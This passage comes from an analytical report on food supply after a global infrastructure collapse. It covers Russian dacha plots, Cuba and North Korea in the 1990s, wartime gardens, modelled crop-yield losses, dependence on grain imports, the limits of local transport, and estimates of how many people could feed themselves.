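Survival International's total of 196 mixes two ways of counting uncontacted peoples. Brazil counts each group separately, so its uncontacted Yanomami appear as eight groups. In Venezuela, up to five Yanomami groups count as one people. Survival International says that counting separate groups everywhere would give a higher total, and that unconfirmed reports could bring its present total to 225.

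EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) cites expert estimates of 100 to 200 groups. This range fits but is weak confirmation, because the article also draws on Survival International. In 2000, the organization estimated that there were at least 70 groups. It attributes the increase to better monitoring and to loggers and miners forcing people into view, so the rise is not evidence that uncontacted peoples are becoming more numerous.

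Nobody knows how many people these groups contain, but if the average group has 50 to 100 members, all 196 together have about 10,000 to 20,000. The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members in an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. That is about 0.03 people per square kilometer, close to the world average before farming. About 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. Outsiders have never been able to count the Sentinelese, who live on an Indian island the size of Manhattan, but guesses usually range from 50 to 200. The Akuntsu of Brazil numbered seven when outsiders contacted them in 1995, and three are still alive.

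Some uncontacted peoples plant gardens as well as forage, and most have metal tools, which they got by trading, raiding villages or finding them washed up on shore. A machete lasts for years, but they can't make new ones, so without an outside supply those who garden would eventually have to clear land with stone or wooden tools. That would take more work, though their ancestors managed without machetes.

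### What a collapse would change for them

At present, industry is the main danger to these groups. By Survival International's count, logging threatens nearly 65% of them, mining more than 40% and agribusiness more than 20%. Drug gangs threaten more than 30%. Survival International expects almost half of the groups to disappear within ten years if nothing changes. It is a campaigning organization with a motive to stress the danger, but the history of contact gives good reason for alarm. In 1964, gunmen working for local colonists killed at least 60 of Brazil's Juma people and left only a handful alive.

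An infrastructure collapse would remove much of this pressure, because bulldozers and gold dredges need diesel, and loggers and drug gangs need distant buyers. If outsiders stayed away, many uncontacted peoples might be safer after a collapse than they are now.

But hungry people would probably move into the forest. Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, has more than 2 million inhabitants. If 1% of them went upriver to hunt and fish, that would be 20,000 people, perhaps more than all the uncontacted people in the world. The forest would also be less well guarded. Brazil's government agents could no longer count on fuel or supplies. The Guajajara Guardians, an Indigenous patrol that has closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads it found in its territory, now use motorcycles, drones and radios. They could still patrol on foot, but would cover less ground.

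The newcomers would bring diseases that uncontacted peoples have little or no resistance to. Survival International reports that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon. At that rate, some of the survivors would be children whose parents had died. Influenza and other diseases nearly wiped out the Matis of Brazil after contact in the 1970s. A Matis woman quoted in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) remembered that people were too weak to bury their dead, and that she was left alone with two baby brothers.

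The Sentinelese are better protected than most uncontacted peoples because the sea surrounds them and they attack anyone who lands. They killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, and an American missionary in 2018. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, but a coast guard helicopter that flew over the island days later found no sign that the Sentinelese had been harmed. In a collapse, more boats would probably come, and a single passenger with influenza could do the islanders more harm than the tsunami did.

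## Household plots and city gardens in collapse and war

City people who run short of food have more often planted gardens than moved into the forest to forage. In the twentieth century, Russians, Cubans, North Koreans and Britons all turned to household plots when their usual supplies failed. The amount of food these plots can add depends first on their size.

### The land one adult needs

Potatoes are the obvious crop, because they yield many calories on little land and need no mill. An adult who needs 2,500 kcal a day would have to eat about 3.6 kg of them, at roughly 700 kcal per kilogram after peeling, or 1,300 kg a year. Suppose 15% of the harvest rots in storage and the grower keeps back 2 tonnes per hectare to plant the next spring. PotatoPro, a trade site, gives an average yield of 13 tonnes per hectare for Russia's household plots and private farms. At that yield, one adult needs

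1,300 kg ÷ (13,000 × 0.85 − 2,000) kg per hectare ≈ 0.144 hectares

or 1,440 square meters, about a fifth of a soccer field.

| Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Land for one adult | Seed potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,210 m² | 240 kg |
| 13 | 1,440 m² | 290 kg |
| 10 | 2,000 m² | 400 kg |
| 6 | 4,200 m² | 840 kg |

Russian households harvested about 15 tonnes of potatoes and vegetables combined per hectare in 2024, based on the areas and harvests in Rosstat's official yearbook, *Сельское хозяйство в России* (2025). But they could buy fertilizer and pesticide. For beginners without either, 10 tonnes per hectare would probably be a good harvest, and a bad year of late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine, could reduce it to 6 or less.

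Seed would be the first obstacle. The 290 kg of seed potatoes in the second row would feed the same adult for 80 days, so a hungry family would be tempted to eat them. Growers can perhaps halve the weight they need by cutting tubers into pieces, each with at least one bud. Even then, a city with a million adults would have to find about 145,000 tonnes of seed potatoes and move them without trucks.

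Potatoes take three to four months from planting to harvest. In a climate like Moscow's, people who lost their food supply in October could not plant potatoes until May or harvest them until August, ten months after the loss. Radishes and lettuce are ready in a month or two but contain almost no calories.

### Russia after the Soviet Union

Many Russians already had gardens when the economy collapsed in the 1990s. The Soviet government had given city dwellers plots during the Second World War and many more at the end of the 1980s. *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues, 2000) reports that 58% of households had some land by 1994 and that about half of urban households grew food in 1998.

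A city family's plot, or dacha, was typically 600 square meters of land outside town. Planted entirely with potatoes and yielding 13 tonnes per hectare, it would feed one adult for five months, or the family of four from the earlier examples for seven weeks. Village plots average about half a hectare, enough to feed that family all year, but a minority of large plots raises the average.

The plots' share of national production was very high for a few foods:

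| Share of Russia's supply from household plots | Late 1990s | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 91% | 93% | 59% |
| Vegetables | 77% | 80% | 46% |
| Milk | 47% | 52% | 31% |

The first column comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Copes With Crisis in Agriculture*, the second from Sharashkin's *The Socioeconomic and Cultural Significance of Food Gardening in the Vladimir Region of Russia* (2008), and the third from Rosstat. The decline since 2004 seems to have leveled off. In 2025 households grew 11.4 million of Russia's 19.5 million tonnes of potatoes, or 58%, according to Interfax's *Russia achieves self-sufficiency in potatoes in 2025* (2026).

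Household plots covered 11 million hectares in 2006, and families farmed 7.6 million of them. Sharashkin, a gardening enthusiast, calculates that the plots produced 38 times as much value per hectare as the rest of Russian agriculture, assuming that households had 2.9% of the farmland. Their share of the farmland in use was 6% according to the 2006 census, which Sharashkin also cites, and using that share would cut the advantage to about 18 times. A hectare of vegetables is also worth far more than a hectare of wheat, even when it contains fewer calories. Clarke and colleagues point out that much of the "household" meat and milk came from animals that grazed on collective farms and ate the farms' fodder.

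Russian households grew little grain. They had 1% of the grain land in 2006 and grew 1.2% of the grain in 2024. In 2004 they grew 33 million tonnes of potatoes, or about 230 kg for each of 144 million Russians. That is 440 kcal a day, a fifth of what a person needs, before subtracting seed, animal feed and losses.

Bread made up much of the rest. Russia's grain harvest fell by about half in the 1990s, but people ate only about 10% less grain, while grain fed to animals fell by 66%, according to FAO's *Food Security*. By 2000, farmers had fewer than half as many cattle and pigs as in 1988. USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Security Assessment* (2004) found that Russians ate at least as much bread and potatoes as before. So the country got through the decade largely by feeding less grain to livestock and importing meat. Large farms still grew the wheat with tractors, and trains and power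 stations still ran.

### Whether the plots fed the poor

In the 1990s, many Russians and foreigners believed that gardens were keeping the poor alive. The head of Russia's Peasants' Party told the Los Angeles Times that people would starve if they did not grow their own food. Clarke and colleagues tested this belief against two national data sets and a survey of nearly 4,000 households in four cities.

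There was little evidence that urban Russians relied on garden plots to get through economic hardship. Urban families grew only 8% of their food by value in 1998, compared with 40% in the countryside, and Muscovites grew virtually none. Households with a car or motorcycle were much more likely to grow their own potatoes, while unpaid wages and layoffs made almost no difference. Gardening households worked an average of 860 hours a year on their plots, yet spent as much on food as households without plots.

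Middle-income households were the most likely to grow at least half of their own potatoes, after the researchers allowed for cars, family size and city. Compared with these households, the odds were 25% lower in the poorest fifth, 32% lower in the second-richest fifth and 24% lower in the richest fifth. This weakens the researchers' claim that the poorest households were the least likely to grow potatoes.

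A single survey also can't show whether people take up gardening after they fall on hard times. *The Dacha debate* (Southworth, 2006) followed urban households from 1994 to 2003 and found that they turned to gardening once their economic position became uncertain. *Poverty, subsistence production, and consumption of food in Russia* (Braun, Qaim and Seeth, 2000) likewise concluded that homegrown food was an important way for most households, urban and rural, to cope. Both sides could be right if families with a plot and the means to reach it relied on it in bad times, while the poorest often had neither. *Second agriculture in Belarus and Ukraine* (Yemelyanau, 2009) similarly found that plots helped the poorest Belarusians keep eating during the crisis of 1998, while poor Ukrainians apparently couldn't afford to put enough into theirs to get the same benefit.

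Some of the arguments against the dacha would be weaker in an infrastructure collapse. Clarke and colleagues valued a year's gardening at about one day's pay from a second job, but after a collapse there would be few jobs. Even if 600 square meters of potatoes took all 860 hours, they would return about 640 kcal an hour, roughly twice what a person burns while digging. Distance would matter more, because nine in ten gardeners had to travel to their plots, and the average round trip took from 90 minutes to almost four hours, mostly by car, bus or train.

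### Cuba and North Korea

Russia kept its own oil after the Soviet Union collapsed, but Cuba and North Korea, which had depended on cheap Soviet oil, lost most of their supply.

| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | Down by about half | Down 60% by 1996 |
| Fertilizer | Down by roughly three-quarters | Down 70–80% |
| Food | Average intake fell from 2,899 to 1,863 kcal a day | Grain harvest fell from 8 to 2.5 million tons |
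| Gardens | City plots, mainly for vegetables | Kitchen gardens of about 100 m² |
| Deaths | No famine, but more deaths among the old and among mothers | 240,000 to 1 million from famine |

North Korea is the closest thing to a national trial of an infrastructure collapse. Its mountains and short summers make farming difficult, so the government compensated with industrial inputs. In the 1980s its farmers used some of the most fertilizer per hectare in the world (Noland, 2024). *Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000) traces what happened when energy ran short. Fertilizer plants needed up to 2 million tonnes of coal a year, and the trains that carried it needed electricity. Farms used at least 120,000 tonnes of diesel in 1990 but later got 25,000 to 35,000, because the army kept most of its share. Tractor use fell by 70% to 80%.

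Pumps failed too, with three large pumping stations averaging nearly 600 power cuts a year, and crops got about a quarter less water than they needed. Rice took 10,000 cubic meters of water per hectare, and in one large district pumps lifted it 50 meters on average. A person powering a pump with no energy losses would need about 3,600 days to lift that much water for one hectare.

North Korea's 1996 harvest of 2.5 million tons was 69% below that of 1990. It provided about 1,100 kcal a day for each of roughly 22 million people, before subtracting seed and losses. The official figure for 1990 may be inflated, and floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops and flooded coal mines. Still, the drop was larger than the 50% loss assumed earlier for Asian farms without inputs, even though North Korea never completely lost its fertilizer, fuel or power. That assumption may be too optimistic for farms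 that depend on pumps as well as fertilizer.

Kitchen gardens could not fill such a gap. They average about 100 square meters, according to FAO, and families use them to vary their diet and to grow a surplus to barter. Planted with potatoes, a garden of that size would feed the family of four for eight or nine days. People also cleared fields on steep hillsides, where the soil soon washed away.

In *Famine in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2007) estimate that the famine killed 600,000 to 1 million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. In *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) reconstruct the population from two censuses and estimate 240,000 to 420,000 famine deaths, and 600,000 to 850,000 deaths from worsening living conditions from 1993 to 2008. Their estimates depend on how honestly the censuses were reported. By either estimate, at least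 95% of North Koreans survived the famine, with the help of food aid that began in 1995.

Cubans went hungry but did not starve in large numbers. Adults lost an average of 5.5 kg over five years, according to *Weight changes and health in Cuba*, a medical journal editorial. They ate less and moved more, partly by riding the more than one million bicycles the government handed out. An epidemic of nerve damage linked to poor diet struck more than 50,000 people in 1992 and 1993. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease dropped sharply from about 1996, according to an article on Michigan State University's website. Some writers have treated this drop as a benefit of the crisis, but critics say that official statistics hide much of the harm and that death rates among the elderly had risen by 20% by 1993.

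Cuba's city gardens made vegetables available again in Havana. Gardeners filled raised beds with compost on vacant lots, and from 1994 they could sell their surplus at legal markets. But most of the expansion came after 1993, the hungriest year, and the main crops were low in calories. Cuba kept importing rice, wheat, beans and cooking oil by ship, and the ration system distributed them fairly evenly.

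Those imports largely explain why Cuba escaped famine. Before the crisis, Cuba bought perhaps half of its calories abroad, while North Korea grew most of its own grain. But North Korea's farms needed more energy than the country could supply, and it had little foreign currency to replace the lost harvest. Cuba earned dollars from tourists and received money from Cubans' relatives abroad. Its climate also allows some crops to grow all year.

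Politics made the difference larger. North Korea's ration system stopped feeding much of the population, and the government restricted travel and private trade while people starved. The government still tries to control who gets food by opening state food shops and suppressing markets, according to *Is There a Famine in North Korea* (2025), a report from the American human rights group HRNK. In a worldwide collapse, though, even a well-run Cuba would receive no imports, so its experience is weak evidence of how many people gardens could save.

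### Gardens in wartime

The best-known statistic about wartime gardens is that Americans grew 40% of their fresh vegetables in them at the peak of the "victory garden" campaign in 1943 and 1944. About 20 million gardens produced an estimated 8 million tons a year, or 54 kg for each of 135 million Americans. At 300 kcal per kilogram, a high estimate for vegetables, that supplied each person with about 44 kcal a day, or 2% of what a person needs. The gardens freed canned food and freight cars for the army, while mechanized farms kept producing the wheat, corn and meat.

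Britain was at greater risk of food shortages because it had imported most of its food before the war and German submarines were sinking the ships that carried it. The number of allotments, small plots that councils rent to residents, rose from about 800,000 to 1.4 million. But most of the extra calories came from farmers who plowed up pasture for wheat and potatoes, using several times as many tractors as before. Convoys still brought in about half the prewar tonnage of food.

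Serb forces besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to early 1996, often cutting off its water, gas and electricity. People planted vegetables in parks and on balconies and cut down the trees for firewood. A United Nations airlift delivered about 160,000 tonnes of aid, mostly food, to some 350,000 people over three and a half years. That comes to about 360 grams per person a day, or 1,250 kcal if all of it had been flour. More arrived by road and through a tunnel under the airport. Without these supplies, the vegetables people grew would hardly have delayed starvation.

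Ukraine entered the war in 2022 with much larger gardens. Households grew nearly all of its potatoes and most of its vegetables. But when FAO surveyed more than 5,200 rural households late that year, about a quarter had cut back or stopped farming because of the war, including 38% of those near the front. Shelling and mines kept some people off their land, and others could not afford fuel or fertilizer. Ukraine is a poor test of living without trade, because trucks kept running and most shops away from the front still had bread even when Russian missiles blacked out much of the country that winter.

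### How much land a city has

Most large cities have far too little land to feed their people. New York City has about 92 square meters of land per inhabitant, counting streets and buildings, London about 175 and Paris about 50. If people could plant potatoes on a fifth of that land, each New Yorker would have 18 square meters, which would feed an adult for less than five days a year. A Londoner's share would last nine days and a Parisian's two or three.

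Fields outside the city would have to provide the rest. *Resilience to Abrupt Global Catastrophic Risks Disrupting Trade* combines urban gardens with nearby farmland in a case study of a median-sized city, but the farmland would still rely on machines. Without machines, people could only farm land within walking or cart-hauling distance. At 2,100 kcal a day, an average person needs about 1,210 square meters of potatoes. New York's 8.5 million people would need over 10,000 square kilometers, a circle with a radius of 57 km if all of it were good farmland. A town of 20,000 would need only 24 square kilometers, and nobody would have to walk more than about 3 km to the fields. Townspeople could farm this land daily if they had seed, tools, enough food to last until the first harvest, and the landowners' consent.

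## Why deaths would fall unevenly between regions

Farmland near a town can feed the townspeople only if it isn't already feeding somebody else. France has fewer than four people for each hectare of cropland, while Egypt has about 30.

Without trucks and ships, most grain would stay near the fields it grew in. If the world's grain were shared evenly, it might nearly be enough even after a collapse. FAO forecasts a cereal harvest of 2,980 million tonnes for 2026, according to Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT*. That is about 360 kg for each of 8.3 billion people. Someone who needs 2,100 kcal a day and eats only grain needs about 219 kg a year. If harvests fell by 45%, each person's equal share would be almost 200 kg before seed and storage losses, and roots, beans and oil crops would add to it.

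### A map of yield losses

Moersdorf and colleagues made the first worldwide map of crop yields in an infrastructure collapse. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across at the equator. For each cell they collected yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, along with nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, pesticide use, the irrigated share of cropland, machine use, temperature, moisture and soil. No worldwide map of farm machinery exists, so they inferred machine use from how farmers till the soil. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

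ln(yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticide + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machines + climate and soil terms

Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, each lost input removes a percentage of the remaining yield. Going from the heaviest nitrogen use to none lowers wheat yields by 45%, and the same change in pesticides lowers them by 39%. A wheat field that loses both keeps about a third of its yield (0.55 × 0.61 ≈ 0.34), before counting the loss of machines and pumps. Maize depends most on irrigation, which accounts for up to 40% of its yield, and soybeans depend most on machinery, which accounts for 36%.

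In their scenario, powered pumps stop at once, but stored fuel keeps tractors running for the first year. From the second year on, the only nitrogen the researchers counted comes from working cattle, one for every 5 hectares. Each animal excretes about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, so each hectare gets about 8 kg. Average yield losses then reach 35% to 48%, depending on the crop.

| Continent | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year on |
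|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | 44% |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% | Almost 48% |

Yields fall more in Asia than in Europe in the first year, probably because so many Asian fields depend on pumps, but less once the tractors stop. Some local losses are much larger than the averages, and yields in Central Europe fall by as much as 75%. Maize yields drop sharply in the first year along the Nile and in southern India, southern Brazil and the central United States, and from the second year in Ukraine, Argentina and northern China. Rice yields fall furthest in southern India, South-East Asia and most of China.

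### Small losses from small harvests

The African figure is the most doubtful. The model overestimates yields where real yields are very low, so its predicted yield after the collapse can exceed what farmers harvest today. The researchers recorded a loss of zero in those cells. They also had to leave out many African cells when they fitted the model, because they had no data on pesticides or machinery there.

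Other weaknesses affect every continent. In the model, rice yields implausibly rise by more than 10% when pesticides disappear, so its estimate of rice losses is too low. The equations were checked on a random fifth of the cells, but this test was easy to pass because neighboring cells resemble each other. The missing data on seed and crop varieties probably make the estimated losses too low as well. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, put the loss at 60%.

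The model also assumes that farmers can still work all of today's cropland with animals and hand tools. France has about 18 million hectares of arable land, so at one animal per 5 hectares it would need 3.6 million cattle trained to pull a plow. It has several times that many cattle, but hardly any have been trained.

Even if every percentage were correct, the map would be a poor guide to hunger because it doesn't show how much food is left. A Central European wheat field that yields 7 tonnes per hectare would still yield 1.75 tonnes after a 75% loss, while an African grain field with the average yield of 1.5 tonnes would yield 1.1 after a 26% loss. The European field also usually has fewer people living around it.

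### What happens to imports

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the yield losses from the second year onward to a model of world trade in 2022. If a country's yields fall by 30%, the model cuts all its exports by 30%. Most countries then lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. Losses for single crops are mostly at the lower end of that range. Wheat and rice imports typically fall by 20% to 30%, though some African and European countries lose 40% to 60% of their wheat imports. Russia moves slightly ahead of the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter, probably because its farmers use fewer inputs.

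Jehn and colleagues describe these losses as a minimum because they left out export bans and the loss of transport. If an exporting country keeps its own consumption unchanged after a poor harvest, importers bear the whole loss. For example, a country might harvest 100 million tonnes of wheat, eat 60 million and export 40 million. If the harvest fell by 30% and its people still ate 60 million tonnes, only 10 million would be left to export, a fall of 75%.

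The loss of transport matters even more. Without fuel for ships, trains and trucks, nearly all grain imports would stop, even if exporters had grain to sell. Refitting ships with sails or running engines on gas made from wood might eventually restore some trade, but many importing countries would run out of grain within months.

### Poor countries that live on imported grain

Poor farmers use few industrial inputs, so it is tempting to conclude that poor countries would be safe. Some of them import most of their grain. The usual measure is the cereal import dependency ratio, which Food Systems Dashboard's *Cereal import dependency ratio* defines as

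(imports − exports) ÷ (production + imports − exports) × 100

In FAO's *Cereal import dependency ratio, top countries (2020–2022)* (2024), the countries that relied on imports for more than 90% of their cereals include Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but also Djibouti, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu and Cabo Verde. Lesotho, the Republic of the Congo and Papua New Guinea were above 90% in the 2018–2020 edition (2023), and Yemen was in the 2017–2019 edition (2022). The ratio exceeds 50% in much of North Africa and the Near East, according to Miller Magazine's *Global grain output under pressure*.

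The ratio covers only cereals, so it can make a country look worse off than it is. Papua New Guinea imports nearly all its rice and wheat, but most villagers there live on root crops from their own gardens. Djibouti, by contrast, has almost no farmland of any kind.

Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*, simulated harvest failures in the major producing countries and traced the resulting shortages through the trade network. They found that import dependence and production per person best explain how much of its staple food supply a country keeps. North Korea, Chad and Eritrea keep the most, while the ten countries that keep the least include Bahrain, the Maldives, Comoros, Solomon Islands and Somalia.

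That ranking fits an infrastructure collapse poorly. The largest failure in the simulation is 1% of world production, and the simulation never reduces North Korea's own harvest, which fell so far when the country lost its inputs in the 1990s. A high score means only that a country keeps most of what it has now, even if that is very little. Lesotho ranks fourth, although it was importing more than 90% of its cereals a few years earlier. A country can rank well if its suppliers keep delivering, which they would not do in a collapse.

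### How far away the food is

National figures also don't show how far food has to travel within a country. A study described in Aalto University's *Relying on local food is a distant dream* estimated how close to home people could get their crops. The researchers divided the world into cells about 50 km across and used data from 2006 to 2010 to compare the food grown in each cell with the food its inhabitants ate. In their model, each cell's harvest met local needs first, and any surplus went to cells with a shortage by the routes that minimized total transport cost.

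| Crop | People who could get all they eat of it within 100 km |
|---|---|
| Rice | 28% |
| Wheat, barley and rye | 27% |
| Beans and other pulses | 27% |
| Millet and sorghum | 22% |
| Maize, and cassava and similar roots | 11–16% |

Half of the world's people could get their wheat, barley and rye from within 900 km, but a quarter would need supplies from more than 5,200 km away. Half could get their rice from within 650 km.

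These shares don't show how many people could live on local food. The study held diets fixed, so a Nigerian who eats some bread counts as dependent on distant wheat, even if cassava grows nearby. It also left out grain that people could eat but that went to animals and fuel, including about three-quarters of the world's maize. Both choices make local supply look too small. But the study's harvests were grown with today's fertilizer and pumps, and would be smaller without them.

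Without fuel, even 100 km is a long way. A city of a million people needs about 600 tonnes of grain a day. If an ox cart carries 500 kg and covers 25 km a day, a round trip to a farm 100 km away takes eight days. The city would need

600,000 kg ÷ (500 kg ÷ 8 days) = 9,600 carts

and 19,200 oxen, all of them away from the plow. If the farms were 25 km away, 2,400 carts would be enough. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2021* (2021) examined food transport in 90 countries and found that in nearly half of them, closing the most important roads or other links would lengthen local journeys by 20% or more. Replacing trucks with oxen would make a journey that now takes two hours last four days.

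### Four countries

France, Egypt, Chad and Yemen combine these factors in very different ways. FAO's *GIEWS Country Brief The Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026) forecasts that Egypt will need to import 29 million tonnes of cereal in 2026/27, and FAO's *Yemen* (2026) forecasts that Yemen will need to import 5.2 million tonnes in 2026. The other figures are rounded from recent national totals. The yield losses are assumptions. France's is the worst local loss in the model, Egypt's is a guess of 60% because nearly every field there needs irrigation, and Chad's and Yemen's are the averages for their continents.

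| | France | Egypt | Chad | Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported share of cereals | None (net exporter) | 56% | Under 10% | 92% |
| People living in towns and cities | 82% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Grain harvest per person today | 870 kg | 190 kg | 130 kg | 10 kg |
| Assumed yield loss | 75% | 60% | 26% | 32% |
| Grain left per person | 217 kg | 77 kg | 96 kg | 7 kg |
| Share of everyone's energy need | 99% | 35% | 44% | 3% |
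| Share of rural people's need, if they kept all of it | 550% | 61% | 59% | 5% |

France would lose the most grain and still have almost enough for everyone, partly because people could eat the barley and maize that are now fed to animals or exported. But people would struggle to harvest the grain without combines and move it to the cities. Many city dwellers could therefore starve while villagers had over five times the food they need.

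Even Egypt's villages would run short of food. Egypt imports 13.5 million tonnes of wheat a year, or about 112 kg per person, which meets half of a person's energy need. The other 15.5 million tonnes of imports are maize, mostly for poultry, cattle and fish farms, and losing it would reduce people's calories less. The assumed yield loss may be too high, because canals carry Nile water by gravity and farmers often need to lift it only a meter or so. At that height, pumping enough water for a dry-season wheat crop would take about two weeks, compared with 145 days from a 10-meter well. But even if Egyptian yields fell by only 40%, the harvest would cover about half of the country's need.

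The month of the collapse would matter in Egypt too. By mid-June 2026, the government had bought 4.7 million tonnes of wheat from farmers, enough to feed the whole country for about two months. In March, before the harvest, the government's stores would be much lower.

Chad would fare better than its poor result in the table suggests, because grain supplies only a little over half of the food its people need today. They also eat groundnuts, cassava, milk and meat, most of which need few industrial inputs. Chad might keep about four-fifths of the food it needs. Many people would go hungry, as many do now, but far fewer would starve than in Egypt.

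Yemen is as poor as Chad, and 60% of its people live in the countryside, yet the grain it grows would feed its population for less than two weeks. Its farmers also grow vegetables and keep goats, but much of the irrigated land is planted with qat, a shrub whose leaves people chew as a stimulant. If the trade model were right and Yemen lost only 25% to 50% of its imports, the rest would provide 60 to 90 kg of grain per person. In an infrastructure collapse, Yemen would get almost no imports.

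### Moving from the city to the village

If food can't reach the cities, people can move to where it grows. This helps less where the land is already crowded. The table shows rural people per hectare of cropland today, the figure if everyone moved to the countryside, and how many people a hectare of grain might feed without inputs. The last column applies the yield losses above to average grain yields of 7 tonnes per hectare in France and Egypt and 0.9 in Chad and Yemen, and subtracts 20% for seed and storage losses. Egypt gets two harvests a year.

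| | Rural people per hectare | If everyone moved | People a hectare might feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Egypt | 17 | 30 | 20 |
| Chad | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Yemen | 18 | 30 | 2 |

In France, people leaving the cities would probably increase the harvest, because the present rural population couldn't work most of the land without machines. One person can dig about half a hectare by hand. In Egypt, villages already have enough workers, so newcomers would need food without adding much to the harvest. The country could still grow more grain by planting it in place of cotton and animal fodder.

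The world has 1.57 billion hectares of cropland, according to Miller Magazine, or one hectare for about every 5.3 people, 2.2 of them rural. If grain yields fell 45% from today's average of a little over 4 tonnes per hectare, a hectare could still feed about eight people. That would be enough land if everyone could reach it, but much of the spare land is in North America, Russia and Australia, while many of the people are in Asia and the Middle East.

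Newcomers also eat from the day they arrive and harvest nothing for months. Suppose a village of 400 people has just harvested enough grain to feed 480 for a year. If 200 relatives come from the city, the grain will last less than ten months. If they come in the lean season instead, the village may have nothing to share until the next harvest. The newcomers would also need seed and tools to add to that harvest.

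At the end of the Second World War, bombing, evacuation and hunger drove many people out of Japan's cities and into the countryside. Tokyo's population fell from about 7.4 million in 1940 to 3.5 million in late 1945. The population outside the cities grew from about 45.5 million to 52 million, which raised the number of people per hectare of farmland from 8.3 to 9.5, based on roughly 5.5 million hectares. City dwellers who stayed behind rode trains to the villages to trade clothing for rice and sweet potatoes.

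Japan's 1945 rice harvest was about a third below normal because fertilizer and labor were short and the weather was bad. Some officials feared that millions would starve, but mass famine didn't follow. Japan had advantages that an infrastructure collapse would remove. Trains still ran, the government still collected rice from farmers for rationing, and American grain began to arrive in 1946. Japan's rural population also grew by only about 14%, whereas Egypt's would grow by 75% if everyone in its cities moved to the countryside.

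### The end of food aid

In March 2026, 41 countries needed outside help with food, according to FAO's *Crop Prospects and Food Situation* (2026). Thirty-one of them are in Africa, which has the smallest losses in the yield model. According to the World Bank's *Food Security Update 120* (2025), the UN World Food Programme counts 20% more people facing acute food shortages than in 2020.

The agency has recently distributed roughly 2.5 to 4 million tonnes of food a year. If people ate nothing else, that would feed

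2.5 to 4 billion kg ÷ 219 kg ≈ 11 to 18 million people

Aid usually supplements other food, so it reaches many more people than that. Still, Egypt alone imports more than three times as much wheat as the agency's yearly total. Losing ordinary trade would therefore kill far more people than losing aid, but losing aid would kill sooner, because recipients often have no stored food and nothing left to sell.

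Yemen already suffers both losses in a mild form. In government-controlled areas, FAO expects 5.4 million people, half of those surveyed, to be acutely short of food between October and December 2026, partly because donors have cut assistance. In the areas under the authorities in Sana'a, aid operations are suspended. Fuel imports in August were about 85% lower than a year earlier, and no diesel or petrol came through the northern ports. Wheat still arrived, but expensive transport made it harder to afford.

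### When the rains fail

Weather already causes large losses in single countries. Russia's wheat harvest fell by 34% in 2010 and the American maize harvest by 13% in 2012, as Zhu and colleagues note. A drought in 2025 halved Lebanon's cereal harvest and left Syria 2.5 to 2.73 million tonnes short of wheat, according to the farming website Wikifarmer. Syria's shortfall equals a year's grain for about 12 million people. Today a country with such a shortfall imports wheat or asks for aid.

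Trade also evens out the weather within a country. Suppose each district loses its harvest one year in ten, and the bad years strike different districts at different times. With trucks, a country of many such districts is about 10% short in a typical year, and everyone eats slightly less. Without trucks, one district in ten has no harvest while its distant neighbors have plenty. Over five years, the share of districts that lose at least one harvest is

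1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In the Sahel, bad years come more often. If the chance of a bad year is one in five, the share rises to 67%. Few droughts destroy a whole harvest. Real droughts also often cover many districts at once, so some years would be better than this and others much worse. Fields watered by gravity canals would be safer, unless the river failed too.

A drought that halves the harvest can leave a district short of food for months. If the district normally harvests 20% more than its people eat, half that harvest falls 40% short of what they need. Storing enough to cover that gap takes two good years, even if nothing stored is lost. A drought in the first or second year of a collapse would come before the district had saved enough.

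## An estimate of how many people could feed themselves

No census counts the people who could feed themselves through an infrastructure collapse, and even the data on farms are incomplete. By April 2025, only 66 countries had results from the latest round of farm censuses, according to FAO's *Structural data from agricultural censuses. April 2025 update* (2025).

### Published figures that come close

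In the 35 countries with data, an average of 26% of working-age people produced food mainly for their own households, according to Sunday Observer's *Subsistence foodstuff producers play crucial role in achieving food security* (2025). The same share of the world's roughly 6 billion working-age people would be about 1.6 billion. But the average gives Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 people, the same weight as Vietnam, which has about 100 million. It also includes people who did as little as one hour of this work in a month.

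The closest estimate to a world figure comes from *Nature-dependent people* (Fedele, Donatti and colleagues, 2021), which combined surveys of more than 5 million households in 85 tropical countries. It checked whether each household got its drinking water, cooking fuel, floor material and livelihood directly from nature. About 1.2 billion people, or 30% of the population, met at least three of these four needs that way.

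Food is not one of the four, so a family that grows cotton and buys all its rice still counts as living from nature. A hand pump on a borehole does not count as a natural source of water, though it would keep working in a collapse. Having a dirt floor counts as living from nature, but it doesn't affect whether a family can feed itself. The total leaves out China. The paper mentions in passing that around 500 million people live directly from smallholder farming, but that seems to be the number of small farms, not people.

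*Food systems and rural wellbeing* (Woodhill, Kishore and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 2 to 3 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, about 60% of the rural population there, live in households that farm. Most of these households have very little land, and 374 million of the farms are smaller than 1 hectare.

### Counting each household once

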